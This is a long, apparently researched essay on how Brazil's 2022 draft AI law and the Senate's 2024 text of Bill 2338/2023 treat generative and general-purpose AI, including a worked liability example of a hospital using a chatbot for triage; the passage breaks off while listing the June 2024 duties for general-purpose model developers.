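# Generative and general-purpose AI in Brazil's 2022 draft AI law and the Senate's 2024 text

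## What had the commission finished when ChatGPT appeared?

Brazil's main bill on artificial intelligence, Bill 2338/2023, grew out of a draft that a commission of 18 legal experts wrote for the Federal Senate in 2022. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission. Laura Schertel Mendes, who teaches civil law at the University of Brasília, was the rapporteur, the member who compiles and presents the text. The Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, filed a bill based on the draft in May 2023. A temporary committee of senators rewrote it, and the full Senate passed the result on 10 December 2024.

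OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the commission approved its report the next morning. By then, only small formal corrections to the draft remained. The 2022 draft has one sentence on general-purpose systems and no rules for foundation models or generative AI, the categories that ChatGPT made widely known.

### Why the Senate wanted a new text

When Pacheco created the commission on 17 February 2022, three bills on AI were already before the Senate. The news site RedeGN lists them as Bill 5051/2019 by Senator Styvenson Valentim, Bill 21/2020 by Deputy Eduardo Bismarck and Bill 872/2021 by Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo. Bismarck's was the furthest along, since the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, had passed it under an urgency procedure in September 2021. The commission's task was to prepare a *substitutivo*, a single text the Senate could use to replace all three.

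Cueva criticized Bill 21/2020 when he opened a seminar in June 2022, according to the Senate's stenographic record (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2022). He said the bill tied regulation to risk, as the European Union's proposed AI law did, but contained no bans and did not define high-risk AI in advance. It divided supervision among many agencies, as the United States does. Critics found it vague because it set out principles without criteria for applying them to real cases. They objected most to its liability rule, which would generally require people harmed by an AI system to show that somebody was at fault. Cueva thought this ran against the trend elsewhere.

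Bismarck told the commission at its first meeting, on 30 March 2022, that in his bill he had deliberately not tried to foresee everything AI might involve. According to the minutes, Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), he wanted a law that would help Brazil develop its own AI, with patents and university research. His approach has some merit, because broad principles cover any new kind of AI, if only loosely. But concrete duties have to apply to something specific, and the commission had to decide what that would be.

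### How the commission worked

Most of the 18 members were law professors or practising lawyers, many of them specialists in data protection. Danilo Doneda had helped to write Brazil's general data protection law, and Miriam Wimmer worked at the authority that enforces it. Bruno Bioni is co-director of the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil, whose analysis *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (2024) traces Pacheco's bill back to the commission's year of work. Two members worked for the Senate. The commission looked outside its membership for technical knowledge. Juliano Maranhão, a member who had lectured on law and AI since the 1990s, said at the first meeting that he expected to hear from computer scientists and engineers at the public hearings.

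The hearings took place on 28 and 29 April and 12 and 13 May. The commission's final report, Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022), counts twelve panels, more than 50 speakers and more than 30 hours of testimony. Banks, industry associations, universities, digital-rights groups, Google and Meta all sent representatives. Topics included what to regulate, risk and discrimination, civil liability, copyright in databases, and the choice of a regulator. None of the twelve panel titles mentions generative AI or general-purpose systems.

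An international seminar followed on 9 and 10 June, with seven panels and more than twenty speakers. They included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, and two officials of the European Commission, which had drafted the EU's AI law. The Brazilian commission also received 102 written contributions from companies, public bodies, academics, civil society groups and individuals. The Senate's research service added a study of more than 600 pages on AI regulators in 31 countries.

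On 18 May, after the hearings, the members split into five subgroups. Clara Iglesias Keller led the subgroup on concepts and principles, Wimmer led rights and governance rules, Bioni led risk categories and impact assessment, Mariana Valente led measures to encourage innovation, and Doneda led oversight. Each subgroup proposed chapters, which the commission then merged into one text.

The commission originally had 120 days and planned to finish on 12 August, more than three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Senator Eduardo Gomes, who was handling the three earlier bills in the Senate, announced at the opening of the June seminar that Pacheco was granting another 120 days, which moved the deadline to 7 December. Senado Federal lists internal meetings in July, August and September, a working meeting on 20 October, and two more internal meetings on 16 and 24 November. The last meeting was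 six days before ChatGPT's release.

### What the members had in view

When Mendes described AI to her colleagues in March, she spoke of medical diagnosis, predictive policing, court case management, credit scoring, insurance, hiring, and how social networks choose what to show people. She feared wrong diagnoses, hiring programs that had learned old prejudices from their data, and people being jailed because facial recognition had misidentified them. In nearly all of these cases, a system sorts or scores people and somebody acts on the result.

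Several members worried from the start about writing rules for a technology that was still changing. According to Senado Federal, Cueva called it risky to answer questions that nobody had yet formulated. Doneda thought AI's concepts were less settled than those of internet law or data protection had been when Brazil legislated on them. Estela Aranha, a lawyer on the commission, favoured regulating the social changes that come with using AI, because rules about a particular technology go out of date very quickly.

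Most witnesses who spoke on the law's structure at the hearings wanted concrete obligations. But Virgílio Almeida, a professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, warned that a law passed now could create path dependence, making it harder to respond to technologies that had not yet appeared. Paloma Mendes, who spoke for an association concerned with public data governance, argued that detailed technical rules would be obsolete on the day they took effect.

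The resulting draft has three parts, which Mendes called its "pillars" when she presented it, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 10ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), the minutes and transcript of 1 December. One is a list of rights for anyone affected by an AI system, whatever its level of risk, such as the rights to know that they are dealing with AI, to get an explanation, and to contest a decision that matters to them. Another is a scale of risk based on what a system is used for. The draft forbids a few uses, such as social scoring by the state, and classes a longer list as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, health care and the administration of justice. Before a system goes on the market, its provider (the draft's term for whoever develops it) makes a preliminary assessment of the risk. Mendes thought this would be simple, since the provider need only check the system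 against the list. The third part is a set of governance duties for providers and for operators, who use a system in an activity that is not purely personal. Some of these duties, chiefly on transparency, apply to every system. High-risk systems also need documentation, automatic logs, reliability tests and measures against bias. The draft's one sentence on general-purpose systems is in the rules on the preliminary assessment.

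### What ChatGPT was

OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a conversational model and offered it free as a "research preview". ChatGPT illustrates three terms that people often treat as interchangeable.

A *foundation model* is trained on broad data, and others can adapt it to many tasks. ChatGPT is built on one from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series. OpenAI turned it into a chatbot by training it further on sample conversations in which human trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's parts. Trainers also ranked alternative answers from best to worst, and OpenAI used the rankings to train the model towards the kind of answer people preferred.

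*Generative AI* is AI that produces text, images, sound, video or code. ChatGPT produces text and code, so it qualifies.

A *general-purpose AI system* can serve many purposes, including ones its maker did not choose. ChatGPT is also one, because people can ask it to fix a computer program or compare two job applicants without OpenAI having planned for either use.

ChatGPT is a generative, general-purpose system built on a foundation model, but a system can have some of these features without the others. If a hospital supplier uses the same GPT-3.5 model to build a tool that only summarises patient notes, the tool is still generative and built on a foundation model, but it has a single purpose. A program that can only compose piano music is generative but not general-purpose, and it need not use a foundation model. The distinction matters to lawmakers because a duty attached to one of the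 three terms will apply to a different set of companies from a duty attached to another.

A fourth phrase, "general-purpose technology", adds to the confusion. Some witnesses at the commission's hearings used it to describe AI as a whole, much as an economist might describe electricity, and argued that such a technology needs a different kind of regulation from an ordinary product. The phrase used this way doesn't imply that any one AI system has many uses.

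Little of the technology was new on 30 November. The GPT-3.5 model had finished training in early 2022, around the time Pacheco was setting up the commission, and OpenAI mentioned lessons from two generative models it had already deployed, GPT-3 for text and Codex for code. The size of the audience was new, and hardly anyone predicted it. An account that Willison (2023), a software developer, posted on his blog describes a launch so quiet that many OpenAI employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't know it had happened. Some who did know bet on how many people would try the tool in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president reported a million users within five days.

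### The meetings of 1 and 6 December

The commission met for 48 minutes on the morning of Thursday 1 December, the day after ChatGPT's release, to vote on its report. Mendes, who joined by video from Germany, took the members through the draft. Cueva asked for comments, nobody had any, and the commission approved the report.

In the speeches after the vote, Mendes stressed that the text was unanimous, which she said the members had not imagined they could manage. Cueva recalled a fear that they might "err" by doing too little or too much. Only Maranhão talked about what the draft left out. He said the commission had confined itself to relations between providers, operators, users and the people AI affects, and he named the environment, employment and public investment as subjects for later policy. He did not name any type of AI model. Before closing, Cueva said the text would stay unpublished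 until its formal delivery the following Tuesday because a few small adjustments of form remained.

Doneda, who had been too ill to attend the vote, died in the days between it and the delivery meeting on 6 December, and much of that 25-minute meeting went to tributes. Cueva gave a dated account of the year's work and said the draft had a little over 40 articles. Another member, Fabrício da Mota Alves, said the full report was more than 900 pages long, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022).

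The words "ChatGPT" and "generative AI" appear in neither transcript, but little can be inferred from their absence. The sound failed twice during Mendes's presentation on 1 December, so that transcript has gaps. ChatGPT had been out for less than a day at the first meeting and less than a week at the second, and both meetings were ceremonial. Cueva remarked on 6 December that the members had voiced their opinions intensely in internal meetings and very little in public ones. Someone may well have tried ChatGPT over the weekend and seen no reason to mention it at the second meeting, which had become in part a memorial.

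The commission had little time to respond to ChatGPT. Its mandate ran out on 7 December, so reopening the text would have required a second extension. The report became public the day it was delivered (Palhares and Villela, 2023, *Proposta de regulação da Inteligência Artificial é apresentada ao Senado Federal*). Thiago Sombra, one of the last members to speak, called the draft a starting point and said it would need further discussion and changes in the legislature.

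## What would the 2022 draft have required of a model like ChatGPT?

Under the 2022 draft, a company offering a chatbot like ChatGPT in Brazil would have had some duties from the first day, mostly about transparency and data handling. It might also have had the heavier duties for high-risk systems, depending at first on how the company itself described the chatbot's purpose.

### The sentence on general-purpose systems

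Article 13 of the 2022 draft, which Senado Federal printed in the commission's final report, would have required providers of general-purpose systems to include "the purposes or applications indicated" in a preliminary assessment, under the terms of Article 17, which lists fourteen high-risk purposes. The assessment was due before a system went on the market or into service. The draft does not define a general-purpose system.

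The Portuguese phrase could mean either the purposes that the provider indicates or those indicated in Article 17. AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), an unofficial English version of the later bill, which repeats the sentence, supports the first reading by translating the phrase as "intended purposes or applications". Under the second, the provider would have to consider all fourteen listed purposes, whatever it planned to sell. The second reading makes better sense of the reference to Article 17, but it still wouldn't settle the chatbot's classification, because Article 17 covers systems "used for" the listed purposes, and nobody is using the chatbot for anything before its release.

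If the provider decides which purposes are indicated, the sentence in Article 13 requires little. A company can present its chatbot as a writing assistant and leave out medicine, hiring and credit. It has good reason to do so, because indicating a purpose on the high-risk list brings an impact assessment, extra documentation and strict liability. Article 13 does not require the provider to consider uses that it can foresee but has not planned. The draft mentions "reasonably foreseeable" misuse in Article 20 and foreseeable risks in Article 24, but both passages concern high-risk systems, so they would apply only after the provider had decided that its system was high-risk.

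The draft places some checks on a self-serving assessment. The provider must keep a record of it, and the authority enforcing the law can reclassify the system or order an impact assessment. It can also penalise an assessment that is fraudulent, untruthful or incomplete. "Incomplete" is probably the most useful term, since the authority could apply it to a chatbot assessment that ignored medical questions. A company could be fined up to 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil, with a cap of 50 million reais per infraction. However, the provider has to send its preliminary assessment to the authority only if the system is high-risk. Otherwise, the authority would have to learn of the problem some other way, perhaps from a complaint.

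### Does the definition cover a chatbot?

All of this assumes that a chatbot meets the draft's definition of an AI system. Article 4 defines one as a computer system designed to use machine learning or logic to infer, from data that people or machines supply, how to achieve a set of objectives. The system must aim to produce "predictions, recommendations or decisions" that can influence a virtual or real environment, and the definition does not mention content, such as generated text.

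A company could argue that the list is closed, since it has no "such as", and that a poem or a block of code is none of the three. It could add that a court should not interpret the law's definitions broadly, because the law carries fines.

The case for covering chatbots is better, I think a court would have found, on most of the points that matter.

A language model predicts which words should come next, so its output is a prediction in the technical sense. A chatbot also makes recommendations in the everyday sense, such as when someone asks it which laptop to buy. Articles 7 and 19 would also have required companies to tell people when they are interacting with AI, which clearly includes chatbots. Article 13's mention of general-purpose systems is weak evidence that the draft covered models like ChatGPT, because a general-purpose system need not be generative.

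The missing word would have caused more trouble in the chapter on rights, which lets people demand an explanation or a review of a "decision, prediction or recommendation". If a chatbot invented a criminal conviction for a real person, that person would have to argue that the false statement was one of these. Article 9 also gives people a right to correct inaccurate data used by an AI system, but the invented conviction may not appear in that data.

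### The chatbot on its release

Suppose a company releases a chatbot in Brazil and indicates its purposes as drafting, translation and answering general questions. Article 4 expressly counts the company as a provider even if the chatbot is free. The company makes its preliminary assessment, concludes that the chatbot is not high-risk because none of its purposes is on the Article 17 list, and files the record.

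The company still has the general duties of Article 19, which apply throughout the system's life. It must make clear to users that they are dealing with AI and be open about how it governs the system. It must also manage data to reduce discriminatory bias, comply with data protection law, keep training and test data properly organised, and secure the system against attack. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) contrasts the later bill, whose rules on governance and individual rights cover all AI systems, with the EU's approach.

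The data duties would be the hardest for a chatbot's maker to meet. Article 19 calls for techniques that minimise the use of personal data, but training a large language model requires enormous amounts of text, much of it about people. The draft also requires "adequate" measures against bias but has no test of adequacy for a system that can discuss any subject, so the authority would have had to set one by regulation.

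If the chatbot causes harm at this stage, Article 27 presumes that the company was at fault. For example, if a small exporter loses money by relying on a contract the chatbot mistranslated, the company has to prove that it wasn't negligent. Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023), who analysed the later bill for a coalition of Brazilian digital-rights groups, call this an intermediate stage between ordinary fault and strict liability. They were wary of it because fault remains the general rule and strict liability the exception.

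### The hospital starts using it

If a hospital had its nurses type patients' symptoms into the chatbot and used the answers to decide who sees a doctor first, that use would be high-risk, because Article 17 lists applications in health care, including aids to diagnosis. It might also fall under the item on setting priorities for emergency services.

But the preliminary assessment still classifies the chatbot as low-risk, and the draft has no rule for a system whose purpose changes after release. One could read Article 13's words about putting a system "into service" as requiring a new assessment when the hospital starts using the chatbot, but the chatbot's maker would have to carry it out and may not know what the hospital is doing.

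This affects the two main sets of high-risk duties differently. Article 20 applies to anyone who supplies or operates a high-risk system, so the hospital has to comply as an operator because of how it uses the chatbot. Article 22 requires an impact assessment when the preliminary assessment has classed the system as high-risk. Read literally, it requires no impact assessment here until the authority reclassifies the chatbot. A hospital that commissioned a triage tool under its own name would arguably be a provider and have more duties than one using a public chatbot, because it would have to classify the tool as high-risk and assess its impact.

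Article 20 gives providers and operators a single list of duties without dividing the work between them. The hospital could carry out some of these duties alone.

| Duty under Article 20 | What the hospital could do | What it would need from the maker |
|---|---|---|
| Document the system's design, development and use | Record how staff use the chatbot | The history of design and development |
| Keep automatic logs | Save the questions and answers | Notice of changes to the underlying model |
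| Test reliability and accuracy | Compare its answers with experienced nurses' judgements | Earlier test results and known weaknesses |
| Prevent bias arising from the data | Compare results across groups of patients | What the training data contained and whom it left out |
| Make results explainable | Explain what part the chatbot played | The model's logic and relevant criteria |

Article 20 does require giving operators general information on how the model works and, on request, help interpreting particular results. But this duty applies only to high-risk systems, and the maker can argue that it supplied a low-risk writing assistant. Even if the hospital wins that argument, trade secret protection still limits the duty.

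The maker may not fully understand the model's answers either. Azevedo and colleagues accept that systems like ChatGPT are hard to explain, but they also report a widespread view that companies use the "black box" as an excuse for secrecy. They note that an auditor can find bias by examining a system's training data, without tracing each answer. This method is of little use to a hospital that has no access to the data.

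Patients' rights would place more demands on the hospital. Under Article 8, a patient can ask for an explanation of the chatbot's recommendation, including the data processed, their source and the criteria applied. The hospital must answer within fifteen days, which can be extended once by another fifteen. Where a decision could endanger life, Article 11 requires meaningful human involvement and a final human decision, so the hospital could not let the chatbot set the triage order by itself. It is less certain whether the hospital must tell patients about the chatbot beforehand. Article 7 gives people a right to information before they contract for or use a system, and Azevedo and colleagues warn that this wording may leave out people on whom someone else uses a system. Their examples are bank customers and people filmed by facial recognition cameras, but a patient in triage is in much the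 same position.

Article 21 would also require a public hospital to hold a public consultation before using the chatbot and to disclose the data involved, the system's general logic and the test results. The chatbot's maker would again hold much of this information.

### Who pays if the triage goes wrong?

If the chatbot ranked a patient with chest pain as non-urgent, the nurse accepted the ranking, and the patient suffered lasting harm, the hospital would be strictly liable under Article 27 because it was operating a high-risk system. The patient would have to show that the hospital caused the damage, but not that it was careless. Each provider or operator would be liable to the extent of its participation.

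The maker's liability is harder to predict because the draft leaves open whether "high-risk" describes the chatbot itself or only the hospital's use of it. If the chatbot is high-risk, the maker is strictly liable for its share as well. If only the hospital's use is high-risk, the maker is presumed to be at fault but can try to show that it took proper care.

The maker might also invoke Article 28, which frees a provider or operator from liability when the damage results exclusively from the act of the victim or a third party. It would argue that the hospital was that third party, especially if the chatbot's terms of use prohibited medical decisions. This defense would be hard to prove because a bad answer from the chatbot contributed to the harm. Azevedo and colleagues doubted that victims could easily establish each participant's share in a complex AI supply chain, and saw this as an obstacle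 to compensation. Article 29 keeps consumer law in force for consumer relations, which might give some patients a better route to compensation.

### Provisions that could have stretched

The authority could have closed part of the gap without a new law. Article 18 would have let it add systems to the high-risk list if they met at least one of nine criteria. A popular chatbot would easily have met the first criterion, which was large-scale use, and probably the one on low transparency and auditability. The authority would first have had to consult any relevant sector regulator, hold a public consultation and hearing, and analyse the regulatory impact.

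Once a chatbot was listed as high-risk, the duties would have been hard to apply because they assume a system with a known use. Article 20 ties reliability tests to the sector and type of application, and the public summary of an impact assessment has to describe the intended purpose and context. A maker could test a triage tool against doctors' judgement, but it is much less clear what "accurate" means for a system that people also use to write wedding speeches. The authority would have needed to write new tests, and the draft offers little guidance on what they should measure.

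Article 3 includes preventing and mitigating "systemic risks" among the law's principles, and extends this to unintended uses and unforeseen effects. This is the closest the draft comes to later worries about general-purpose models. But the draft does not define systemic risk, although the Senate's later text does, in the version quoted in *Contribuições ao PL 2338/2023* (Batista, 2025). Nor does any article turn the principle into a specific duty. The authority could have cited it when writing regulations, but would have found it much harder to fine a company for breaching it alone.

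Article 42, a copyright exception, might have benefited a model's maker. It allows research organisations, news organisations, museums, archives and libraries to copy works for text and data mining if, among other conditions, the copying does not compete with the works' normal exploitation. Another paragraph extends the exception to "other analytical activities" in AI systems if access to the works was lawful and the activity does not communicate them to the public.

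A company training a language model would have to rely on that paragraph. The draft defines text and data mining as extracting patterns that yield information useful for developing AI systems, which fairly describes training. But the company's case would be weaker if its model wrote stories, because the model may compete with the writers whose stories it learned from. The commission's explanatory memorandum would weaken the case further, since it describes the exception as applying only where the mining is not for "expressive purposes". Article 42 itself does not contain that limit, so a court could have used it as a guide to the commission's intention but would not have been bound by it.

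### What was missing

No article of the draft requires anyone to test a foundation model as such. The reliability tests in Article 20 apply to high-risk systems, so a maker that classified its chatbot as low-risk could release it without checking, for example, whether it would help someone write malicious code. The general security duty in Article 19 might prompt some testing, but it mainly concerns protecting the system's information.

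The draft regulates how companies handle training data but does not require them to publish a description of the data. Affected people can learn which categories of personal data are in use and, on request, the source of the data behind a particular result. The draft gives a novelist no way to find out whether a model was trained on her books. Azevedo and colleagues wanted regulators and research centres to have access to generative systems' training data, both to detect discrimination and to find out who was profiting from protected works.

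The draft also does not require synthetic content to be labeled. It gives people a right to know when they are talking to an AI chatbot, but no clear right to know the origin of an AI-made picture or article that someone forwards to them. Azevedo and colleagues suggested considering mandatory watermarks, but warned that people can get around them.

Finally, the draft does not oblige a model's maker to help other providers that build on the model. If a start-up adapts the chatbot's model into a triage product and sells it to hospitals, the start-up is a provider and must document a high-risk system. It could argue that it is also an operator of the original model and claim the information due to operators under Article 20, but it would meet the same objection as the hospital, that the maker never classed the model as high-risk. Azevedo and colleagues proposed separate roles throughout the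 law for those who develop a system, those who make it available and those who apply it.

### The bill as filed

Pacheco had five months after ChatGPT's release to revise the draft, but *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) left the rules discussed here almost unchanged. The sentence on general-purpose systems is the same, the definition of AI still omits content, and the four absences remain. Most of the edits correct grammar or numbering, but one slightly changes the substance. Under Article 18, the authority could now list a system with high potential for material *or* moral harm, where the draft had said material *and* moral. This makes the criterion easier to meet, though a widely used chatbot would already have qualified because of its scale.

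The bill's justification mentions the popularisation of AI but not ChatGPT, generative AI or general-purpose systems. It repeats the commission's view that data should circulate for training machines without harming copyright holders, but omits the commission's sentence about "expressive purposes". A company defending the use of novels or songs to train a generative model would therefore not have had to address that sentence in the justification.

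## How have Cueva and other members explained the omission?

In their speeches at three public meetings between December 2022 and October 2023, Cueva and six other members defended the draft or described its approach, but none of them gave a direct reason for leaving out generative AI. The closest argument was that rules based on use can cover the new systems anyway. Two members, Maranhão and Sombra, suggested additions.

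### Cueva's speech of June 2023

Cueva spoke on 5 June 2023 at a hearing of the Social Communication Council, which advises Congress on media matters. This was six months after ChatGPT's release and the month after Pacheco filed the bill. According to Senado Federal, Cueva recalled that people had at first doubted whether a general AI law was possible, because nobody could say exactly what AI was or how deeply it would affect society. He said the arrival of ChatGPT and other systems based on large language models ended these doubts and prompted calls for a moratorium and an unprecedented demand for regulation.

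When he described the bill itself, he returned to the systems the commission had always had in mind, such as facial recognition, credit scoring and programs that read job applicants' CVs. He said that because AI would keep changing, the bill defined risks that a legislator or regulator should consider for each current or future use of AI, rather than regulating a product, service or tool.

Towards the end, Cueva returned to generative AI. Before it arrived, people said that regulating an activity that did not yet exist was very risky. Cueva replied that aircraft had gone from wood and cloth to aluminium and jets, and that the safety rules had changed along with them. He conceded that the bill did not have every answer, but said it was flexible and could adapt to the new technology too.

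The comparison with aircraft is a good argument against waiting for a technology to settle before regulating it. It does less to show that the bill was ready for ChatGPT, because the rules for aircraft needed repeated rewriting, and rules for language models would too. Cueva did not say that the draft had left out generative AI, or mention its sentence on general-purpose systems.

Mendes, who spoke next, gave more specific examples. She said ChatGPT made up bibliographic references and could not correctly name Brazil's current president, and she mentioned cases in which generative systems had invented accusations of sexual harassment. She saw these errors as a reason to regulate and said the bill aimed to cover the whole cycle of AI, from training a model to applying it. However, the bill's rights to explanation and review fit an invented accusation as poorly as an invented criminal conviction.

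### Regulating uses was the plan

The members' argument about use predates ChatGPT. At the meeting of 1 December 2022, when the commission approved its report, Filipe Medon said they had tried to regulate AI's interactions with people and not the technology. According to Senado Federal, he was repeating a point from the public hearings. In the explanatory memorandum dated 6 December, the commission wrote that the weight of regulation would vary with the risks of the context in which the technology is used.

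At the June 2022 seminar, according to Senado Federal, Christian Troncoso had applied this idea to a general-purpose language model. He described a restaurant that uses such a model to build two tools. The risk is low for a tool that analyses customers' reviews to find which dishes are popular in which region, but much higher for one that evaluates job applicants. Troncoso concluded that nobody can assess risk "in a vacuum" and that legal duties should depend on specific applications.

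Others shared his view. Irina Orssich, one of the European Commission officials at the seminar, said the EU's proposal was meant to regulate certain uses, not the whole technology. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank that the commission grouped with the private sector, asked in a written contribution for risk to be judged in the context of particular uses.

Bioni made much the same case when the Senate AI committee heard five members of the commission on 17 October 2023. According to Senado Federal, he compared a system that filters CVs with a simple website chatbot. Both might use the same technology, sometimes trained with the same technical parameters, but the CV filter needed much more care because it could keep somebody out of a job. He added that the bill did not fix the risk categories permanently, since the authority could reclassify systems after involving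 business, civil society and academics.

This is a sound reason for not treating every language model as high-risk. If the law did that, a restaurant using AI only to find out whether customers liked the fish would face the same duties as one using it to choose staff.

This explanation is a weaker reason for having no rules for the model itself. If the restaurant's hiring tool were biased, the cause might be a model that another company had trained, as with the hospital's chatbot. Some harms also don't clearly fit on a list of uses. Bioni himself said that generative AI was amplifying disinformation, which none of the draft's fourteen high-risk purposes covers.

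The commission had heard warnings about both lists and self-assessment at the same seminar. Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, discussing when strict liability should apply, said that a list made the law predictable but could not keep up with the market. A system might start as low-risk and become risky as it developed, or combine low-risk and high-risk parts. Eike Gräf repeated a point made by another speaker, Alessandro Mantelero, that companies assessing their own risks could define their practices as harmless. Gräf thought the legislator should decide what is risky.

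The draft partly follows Gräf's advice. Mendes told the members on 1 December that the high-risk list was not just a set of examples, because the commission wanted companies to know for certain what was on it. Some business groups had asked for much more freedom, including Brasscom, a technology industry association, which wanted the law to define no high-risk activities and let companies do the classifying. As a compromise, the commission had companies classify their own systems against a fixed list. This works better for a program with one obvious purpose, such as ranking job applicants, than for a chatbot.

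### Did ChatGPT come too late?

Timing is the most obvious explanation for the omission, and it is partly right, since the commission's mandate ended a week after ChatGPT's release. But Cueva did not give this explanation in his June speech, and none of the five members gave it in October.

But the members knew about general-purpose systems well before that. They put a sentence about them in Article 13, and Troncoso had described such a system in June, more than five months before ChatGPT came out. He also said that developers may train language models by having computers analyse copyrighted texts, and he recommended that Brazil give them legal certainty, as Singapore, Japan and the EU had done through exceptions. The commission took up the subject in the draft's copyright article, even if it did not write the article with chatbots in mind.

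The argument over how to define AI was mostly about how broad the definition should be. According to Senado Federal, academic contributors generally found the definition in Bill 21/2020 too narrow, while the banking federation Febraban found it too broad. Brasscom wanted a restricted definition to avoid excessive regulation, and other contributors asked the commission to exclude ordinary automation. The final report's summary of this debate does not mention GPT or general-purpose systems.

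Stuart Russell thought it was a mistake to start from a definition of AI. He told the seminar that regulation should depend on whether an automated system was making a prediction or a decision. He objected to rules that would cover an AI system but exempt another program that reached identical decisions by other methods. Much like the definition the commission adopted, his description is a very good fit for credit scoring but a rather poor one for a program that writes essays. Russell also said that social media and computer games could manipulate people's behaviour, and that the law should treat such systems as high-risk.

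European lawmakers had gone further on general-purpose systems. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no separate rules for them, but the governments of the EU's member states began adding some to their own version later that year. The Council of the European Union, which represents those governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, the day Cueva's commission delivered its report. Under a separate part of the Council's text, providers of general-purpose systems that could serve high-risk purposes would have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, once the European Commission had adapted those requirements to general-purpose systems in a further legal act. The negotiators had worked out these rules before ChatGPT's release.

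Brazil's commission could therefore have written more than one sentence on general-purpose systems without knowing about ChatGPT. Cueva said in June 2023 that the bill's risk categories were based on the European model, so the members were clearly following events in Brussels. They may have thought the EU governments' additions were too unsettled to borrow. Orssich had told them that even the definition of AI was very controversial in the EU negotiations, and the memorandum warns against transplanting foreign rules into Brazilian law. No member gave this explanation in the 2023 speeches, though it would be reasonable.

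### What members wanted to add

At the October 2023 hearing, Gomes complained that he had heard many warnings about the commission's work but that nobody had brought him a specific point that needed changing. He had recently talked to someone who objected to the report but could not propose a solution. Maranhão, the next speaker, responded by devoting his whole speech to generative AI and foundation models.

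Maranhão said that lawyers in every country were discussing how to adapt legislation to these models, including how the models affect relations between providers, operators and users, and who counts as the author of a work that AI generates. He thought neither question was crucial, and preferred to leave authorship to the courts until case law had developed.

He was much more concerned about the effect of foundation models on the market. Companies used to develop specialised AI systems independently, he said, but now they formed a chain. Suppliers of computing power, expert teams and prepared data come first. Companies that build foundation models or adapt them, for example by training a language model further on legal documents, come next. Those who put the models to use come last. A large foundation model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so he asked whether Brazil wanted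 to build such models or only apply other people's.

Maranhão believed Brazil could lead in Portuguese language models and perhaps play an important part in Spanish ones. He wanted the bill to make this easier through more flexible public procurement, money from existing public funds, and closer cooperation between universities and industry. He thought neither Bill 21/2020 nor Bill 2338/2023 did enough to remove obstacles to investment.

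He then came closer than anyone else to explaining an omission, saying that the commission had discussed promoting investment and had even thought about rules for it, but had not put them in the draft. This agrees with what he said on 1 December 2022, when he named investment, employment and the environment as subjects for later debate. He also said then that the draft's scope was limited because the commission had followed international experience and the academic literature.

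Both remarks concern industrial policy. Maranhão did not say that the commission had considered and rejected duties for the makers of foundation models, and his list of subjects for later in 2022 did not include generative models.

The draft does not make clear what a model's maker owes to companies further down the supply chain. His own account of the market is a good reason to take this question of roles more seriously than he did.

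Sombra's suggestion was closer to this problem. He mentioned the American legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who had spoken about watermarking and labelling at a conference that Mendes and Bioni helped to organise. Sombra was interested in marks that would show where one developer's part in an AI system ends and another's begins, so that the law could limit each one's liability. Such marks differ from labels telling the public that AI made a picture. He tentatively suggested that the senators consider the idea in the next round of changes, and otherwise spoke mostly about AI's benefits.

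Mendes told the October hearing that generative AI could spread disinformation and harm democracy, and she raised questions about the data that companies were using to train it. With municipal elections due in 2024, she asked the senators to consider how to deal with voter manipulation, but she did not propose a rule or say that the bill lacked one. Alves, who did not mention generative AI, argued that the debate over whether to regulate AI was over and that the Senate now had to decide how.

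Six months later, the committee had a preliminary text with a chapter on generative AI. Gomes presented it on 24 April 2024 and thanked Mendes, Bioni and Alves for their collaboration, according to Senado Federal. This suggests that three members who had defended the draft in October were willing to help with a text that went beyond it, though it does not show who proposed the chapter.

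## What did the Senate add in 2024, and where do those rules stand?

Gomes rewrote the bill several times between April and December 2024. In June he listed duties for anyone releasing a general-purpose model, and in November he limited the extra duties to systems that pose a "systemic risk". The Senate passed the bill in December. In August 2026 it was still in the Chamber of Deputies.

### The preliminary text of April

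The committee was considering ten AI bills when Gomes presented his preliminary text on 24 April, and it took suggestions until 8 May. According to Senado Federal's *Ata da 15ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), Gomes wanted a "living law" that Congress could keep up to date. Carlos Viana, the committee's chair, compared AI law to environmental law, which he said always arrives late because industry has moved on to new chemicals. Marcos Pontes, a former science minister, argued that not using AI was riskier than using it, because Brazil would then depend on other countries' technology.

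Three of the ten bills dealt with AI-made images and voices. One required consent to recreate a dead person, another covered advertising, and the third increased penalties for defamation that used AI. Gomes included some of these subjects in his rules on generative AI.

### The duties in the June report

In *Parecer*, his report of 18 June, Gomes (2024) described generative AI mainly as a source of fakes. He worried that synthetic video could defeat an identity check, defame somebody or influence an election. Brazil's electoral court had already banned deepfakes from campaign advertising in February and required a notice on campaign material made with AI.

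The June text added "content" to the outputs in the definition of an AI system, so that generated material such as a poem would be covered without having to count as a prediction. It defined a general-purpose system as one that is based on a model trained on large-scale data and can do many different tasks and serve different purposes, including ones its makers did not develop or train it for. It defined generative AI as a model specifically intended to generate or significantly modify text, images, audio, video or software code.

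The June text also changed what makers of general-purpose systems had to include in the preliminary assessment. The 2022 draft required the purposes "indicated", while the June text required the uses the makers could reasonably expect, such as medical questions put to a chatbot.

Article 32 of the June text then set out what the developer of a general-purpose model had to do before release:

- test for foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment, the integrity of information and the democratic process, and reduce them;
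- document the risks that remained;
- use only data that it had collected and handled lawfully, including under the bill's copyright chapter;
- design for suitable levels of performance, predictability, interpretability and security;
- reduce the use of energy and other resources;
- write technical documentation and instructions clear enough for later developers and deployers.

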